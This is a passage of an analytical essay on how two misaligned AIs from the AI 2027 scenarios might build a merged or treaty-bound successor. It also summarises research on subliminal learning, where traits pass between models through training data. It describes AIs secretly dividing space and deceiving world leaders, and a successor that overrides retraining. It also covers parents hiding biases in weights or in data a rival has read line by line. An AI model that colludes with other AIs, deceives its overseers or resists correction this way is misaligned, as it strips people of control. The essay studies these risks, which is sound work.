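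The damage from a hidden bias depends on whether the parents' goals have diminishing returns. Suppose the parents agree on equal weights, but one secretly changes them to 0.501 and 0.499 in its own favour. If both goals are linear and all matter suits them equally well, the favoured parent gets everything. If both have square-root utilities, it gets 50.2 units out of 100 instead of 50. Diminishing returns therefore make a compromise harder to sabotage as well as easier to define. To gain much, a saboteur would need a much larger bias in the weights, which is easier to find, or a bias hidden elsewhere, such as in the rule for what counts as a paperclip.

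#### Goals that stop making sense

Ngo gives the example of a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get their soul into heaven. After becoming much smarter, the believer concludes that souls, heaven and hell don't exist. They could drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while alive. Or they could keep it unchanged and base every decision on increasingly convoluted guesses about what would matter if God did exist. Ngo regards dropping or adapting the goal as the sensible options, but both change it.

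A merged AI in this position also has to decide what happens to one parent's share. Suppose Consensus-1 learns that something DeepCent-2 valued rests on a mistaken idea of physics. If Consensus-1 drops that goal, the resources go to Agent-5's side. If it adapts the goal, it has to choose among several replacements, some of which would need far more matter than others. The parents could ask it to pick the replacement DeepCent-2 would have chosen, but then it has to predict what a mind that no longer exists would have concluded on reflection.

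#### Discoveries that change the shares

A successor can also keep its goals unchanged and still upset the balance. In the earlier example with 100 units each of iron and brass, a unit of iron made three clips or one tack, and a unit of brass made one clip or three tacks. A successor that weighted clips at 0.6 and tacks at 0.4 therefore made 300 of each. Suppose it then learns to make three clips from a unit of brass as well. Brass is now worth 1.8 points as clips and 1.2 as tacks, so the successor uses all of the metal to make 600 clips and no tacks.

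The thumbtack AI loses everything because its rival's product became easier to make. Unlike an AI that loses a bet about distant planets, it never agreed to this risk. It could have protected itself by insisting on a written minimum, such as 300 tacks whatever happens, or by taking ownership of the brass. Both are terms of a treaty, and the second doesn't require a successor with blended goals.

### A successor made of parts

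Ngo objects that once two agents merge into one that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, no part of it separately protects either one's interests. The two might want the merged agent to care about fairness between them, but no weighting of their original utilities adds that concern. This makes merging very risky when they can't think through every situation in advance. Ngo has proposed a different way to combine agents that addresses this weakness.

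His alternative, *coalitional agency*, treats an agent as a group of parts that compete and cooperate, each made up of smaller parts. He developed it further in 2025. He argues that bargainers who can't foresee every future choice should bargain over a method for making choices. The method should be *incentive-compatible*, meaning that each party does best by following it honestly, because the only way to learn another agent's utilities may be to ask, and that agent could lie.

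The simplest such method is the one parents use with cake, where one child cuts and the other chooses. The thumbtack AI could divide the original iron and brass into two piles and let the paperclip AI pick one. The thumbtack AI can guarantee itself 200 tacks by making the piles equally useful for tacks, and the paperclip AI can guarantee itself 200 clips by taking whichever pile is better for clips. Neither has to believe the other's claims about its goals. If the thumbtack AI knows what its rival wants, it can do better by putting 67 units of iron in one pile and everything else in the other. The paperclip AI takes the iron, because that makes 201 clips and the other pile would make only 199. The thumbtack AI then makes 333 tacks from the rest.

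Ngo lists other simple methods. Each part could control one type of decision, or the parts could take decisions at random, vote, or appoint one part to choose which of them decides. For a complete agent he suggests a prediction market to determine its beliefs, auctions to choose its plans and voting to set its goals. The voting rule he favours picks each voter's first choice with a probability equal to that voter's share of the vote.

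With equal votes, this rule would turn all the metal into clips half the time and into tacks the other half. The winner could make 400 of its own product, so each AI would expect 200. If both voted to make clips from the iron and tacks from the brass, each would get 300 for certain, so they have a reason to strike that bargain. Ngo acknowledges that the rule has a weakness, because a part can start from an extreme position to win larger concessions.

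One objection is that such a coalition is unstable, because its parts might choose a leader at random and become an ordinary maximiser. Ngo replied that a random leader is much worse for everyone than the best available bargain, and that countries that fall into dictatorship tend to be overtaken by countries that don't. The metals example supports his reply, since a random leader gives each AI an expected 200 and cooperation gives each 300. But if the AIs have linear goals and all matter suits them equally well, they value a random choice of leader as much as a split, so the objection holds.

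Wentworth and Lorell's argument about pizza also gives some support to the opposite view, since it gives a coalition's parts a reason to sign contracts that turn them into a single maximiser. But their argument assumes that the parts expect the same offers. A part that can still object would be most useful after a discovery that nobody predicted, like the new use for brass, because a contract signed in advance could then hurt one side badly.

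A coalition still needs something to hold its parts to their old bargains, which is the problem merging was meant to solve. Ngo admits that later versions of an agent may be under enormous pressure to break costly commitments made by earlier, less intelligent versions. He hopes they will keep those commitments because an agent that breaks its past self's promises has no reason to expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now. If this works, a part that gained influence early could keep it even after other parts become much more intelligent, as childhood goals still influence adults. That would benefit DeepCent-2, the weaker parent. But Ngo calls all this speculative, and he hasn't yet formalized it mathematically to show when the old bargains hold.

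### Enforcing terms instead of blending goals

The parents could avoid many of these problems by building a successor that enforces a treaty and doesn't share their goals. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, the follow-up scenario from early 2026, explores this design. Its Consensus-1 publicly enforces an arms-control treaty between nations and secretly enforces the AIs' 50-25-25 division of space. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of China's leaders.

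The treaty requires chips that can run only Consensus-1. The AIs need nearly a year to make enough of them, so in the meantime governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and search for hidden data centres. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. The three AIs are then "fairly certain" that they have built the division of space into its goals, but not entirely confident, because alignment is difficult. They can't do much more about it, so Agent-4 and Deep-2 wait and hope to receive their shares.

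In the story, the compromise holds, and Consensus-1 acts as an impartial arbiter for decades. But the author, identified only as Steven, notes that the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed, leading to an attempted AI takeover and a world war. He wrote the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model. The deal's success in the story is therefore not evidence that such a successor would work, and only the AIs' remaining doubt bears on that question.

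Steven compares Consensus-1 to a government that people accept because they want protection from thieves. He thinks the AIs are right to trust it because they designed it, but that many world leaders are wrong to trust it because they believe the treaty is much narrower than it is. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because citizens can usually change a government without its permission, and nobody in the scenario can do that to Consensus-1.

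Kokotajlo's remarks on the scenario are mostly about the events before the treaty. He says he hadn't carefully considered what two misaligned AIs would do if one were stolen and handed to the other to study, and he likes Steven's analysis of this. He concedes that Agent-4 gives up too easily in AI 2027's slowdown ending, where it "just rolls over and dies". He also suggests that the United States might have kept racing and won, or that a world war might have broken out. He doesn't discuss whether Consensus-1 would stick to the treaty's terms.

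The slowdown ending of AI 2027 also has a treaty-bound Consensus-1, whose main duty overrides any later orders or attempts to retrain it. This keeps either party from tampering with the treaty, but it also keeps anyone from fixing an error. DeepCent-2 lets the American AI overthrow China's government in return for a few extra percent of the resources in space. The Chinese public celebrates a treaty whose actual terms betray its government, and Consensus-1 enforces those terms faithfully, so it protects only the parties that wrote them.

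The main advantage of a treaty-enforcing successor over a blended one is that its parents can remain in existence. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 still has its own goals and can count its planets, so it would notice if Consensus-1 gave it too few. It might not be able to do anything about this, since Consensus-1 controls most of the chips. The treaty could allow amendments when all the parents agree. They could then correct a mistake that suited none of them, although each would have to worry about rivals tricking it into agreeing.

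| | Blended successor | Treaty-bound successor |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | A mixture of what its parents wanted | To carry out the agreed terms |
| What can go wrong | The weights or scales are wrong, a discovery shifts everything to one parent, or a goal stops making sense | The terms have gaps, the successor reads them too literally, or a parent finds a loophole |
| Who could notice | Perhaps nobody, because by its own goals nothing is wrong | Any parent still running, by comparing its share with the terms |

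The treaty looks safer for two AIs that mainly want a secure share of the universe, because a blended successor would have more flexibility and its parents couldn't correct it afterwards. Blending makes more sense if the parents' goals require constant joint decisions, as they might if both had plans for the same planet.

### Traits that pass between models

A successor could also pick up leanings that neither parent meant to give it, if it learns from material its parents produce. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect between language models in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They train a second model, the student, on the numbers, which never mention cats. When they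 ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model whose parameters are public.

Cloud and colleagues didn't find this effect between models that had started out differently. Before training, a neural network is a list of random numbers, called its *initialisation*. Their mathematical analysis suggests that, under certain conditions, if the teacher and the student began with the same list, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs on any subject also moves it towards the teacher in other respects. The analysis gives no reason to expect this if the lists differed.

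Later experiments have given conflicting evidence about how strong the barrier is. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers trained Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated model families, on each other's numbers and collected 5,000 answers for each combination of models and animal. Qwen named cats 2.0% of the time before training on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher, and 1.2% afterwards. In the other direction, OLMo's rate for dogs rose only from 11.9% to 13.2%, and its rate for tigers fell from 11.3% to 6.2%. The researchers concluded that the traits didn't transfer.

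Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that traits can pass between unlike models, but usually much more weakly. They trained thousands of student models under different settings and counted how many preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did. The results below are for students trained on a teacher's numbers, and the gains are medians among the students that passed this test.

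| Teacher and student | Students that passed | Typical gain in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different initialisation and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

Far more students passed than chance would explain, even in the last two rows, and one student in the middle row gained 61 points. But the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. The team also found that some published models shared an initialisation when they were supposed to have different ones, so it had to train replacements.

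The barrier is much lower when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its finished output. The student writes some text, the teacher gives its probabilities for each next word, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Two parents that trained a successor by grading its drafts would be doing something similar. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In 13 of the 30, a teacher from a different model passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own base model.

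Tang and colleagues also found that a preference could pass much more strongly from one model to another than in the reverse direction. Pythia-160M, which has about 160 million parameters, passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but picked up little from any of them. So the more capable parent wouldn't necessarily have more influence on a successor. A parent also couldn't easily judge its influence from how strongly it shows a trait. When the team put the statements that taught teacher models to like bears at the start of each training document instead of the end, the teachers liked bears about as much, but their students picked up substantially less of the preference.

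A student may also acquire traits other than the teacher's own. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how a teacher's preference for one thing, such as emerald as a favourite colour, changed a student's preferences for others, and found that the changes fell into clusters of related traits. A parent that tested the successor only for its rival's known goals might therefore miss a related goal that the successor had acquired.

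We can conclude very little about Consensus-1 from these studies. Each student had one teacher, and most of the traits were mild preferences for animals in fairly small models. A successor with two unlike parents might average their leanings, or it might mostly inherit those of whichever parent was better at passing them on. If Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 write most of Consensus-1 as readable code instead of training it on their own output, the effect may not arise. If they train it, they could build separate prototypes from each parent's output and compare them, although a parent that understood the effect well could use it to hide a bias in data that its rival had read line by line.
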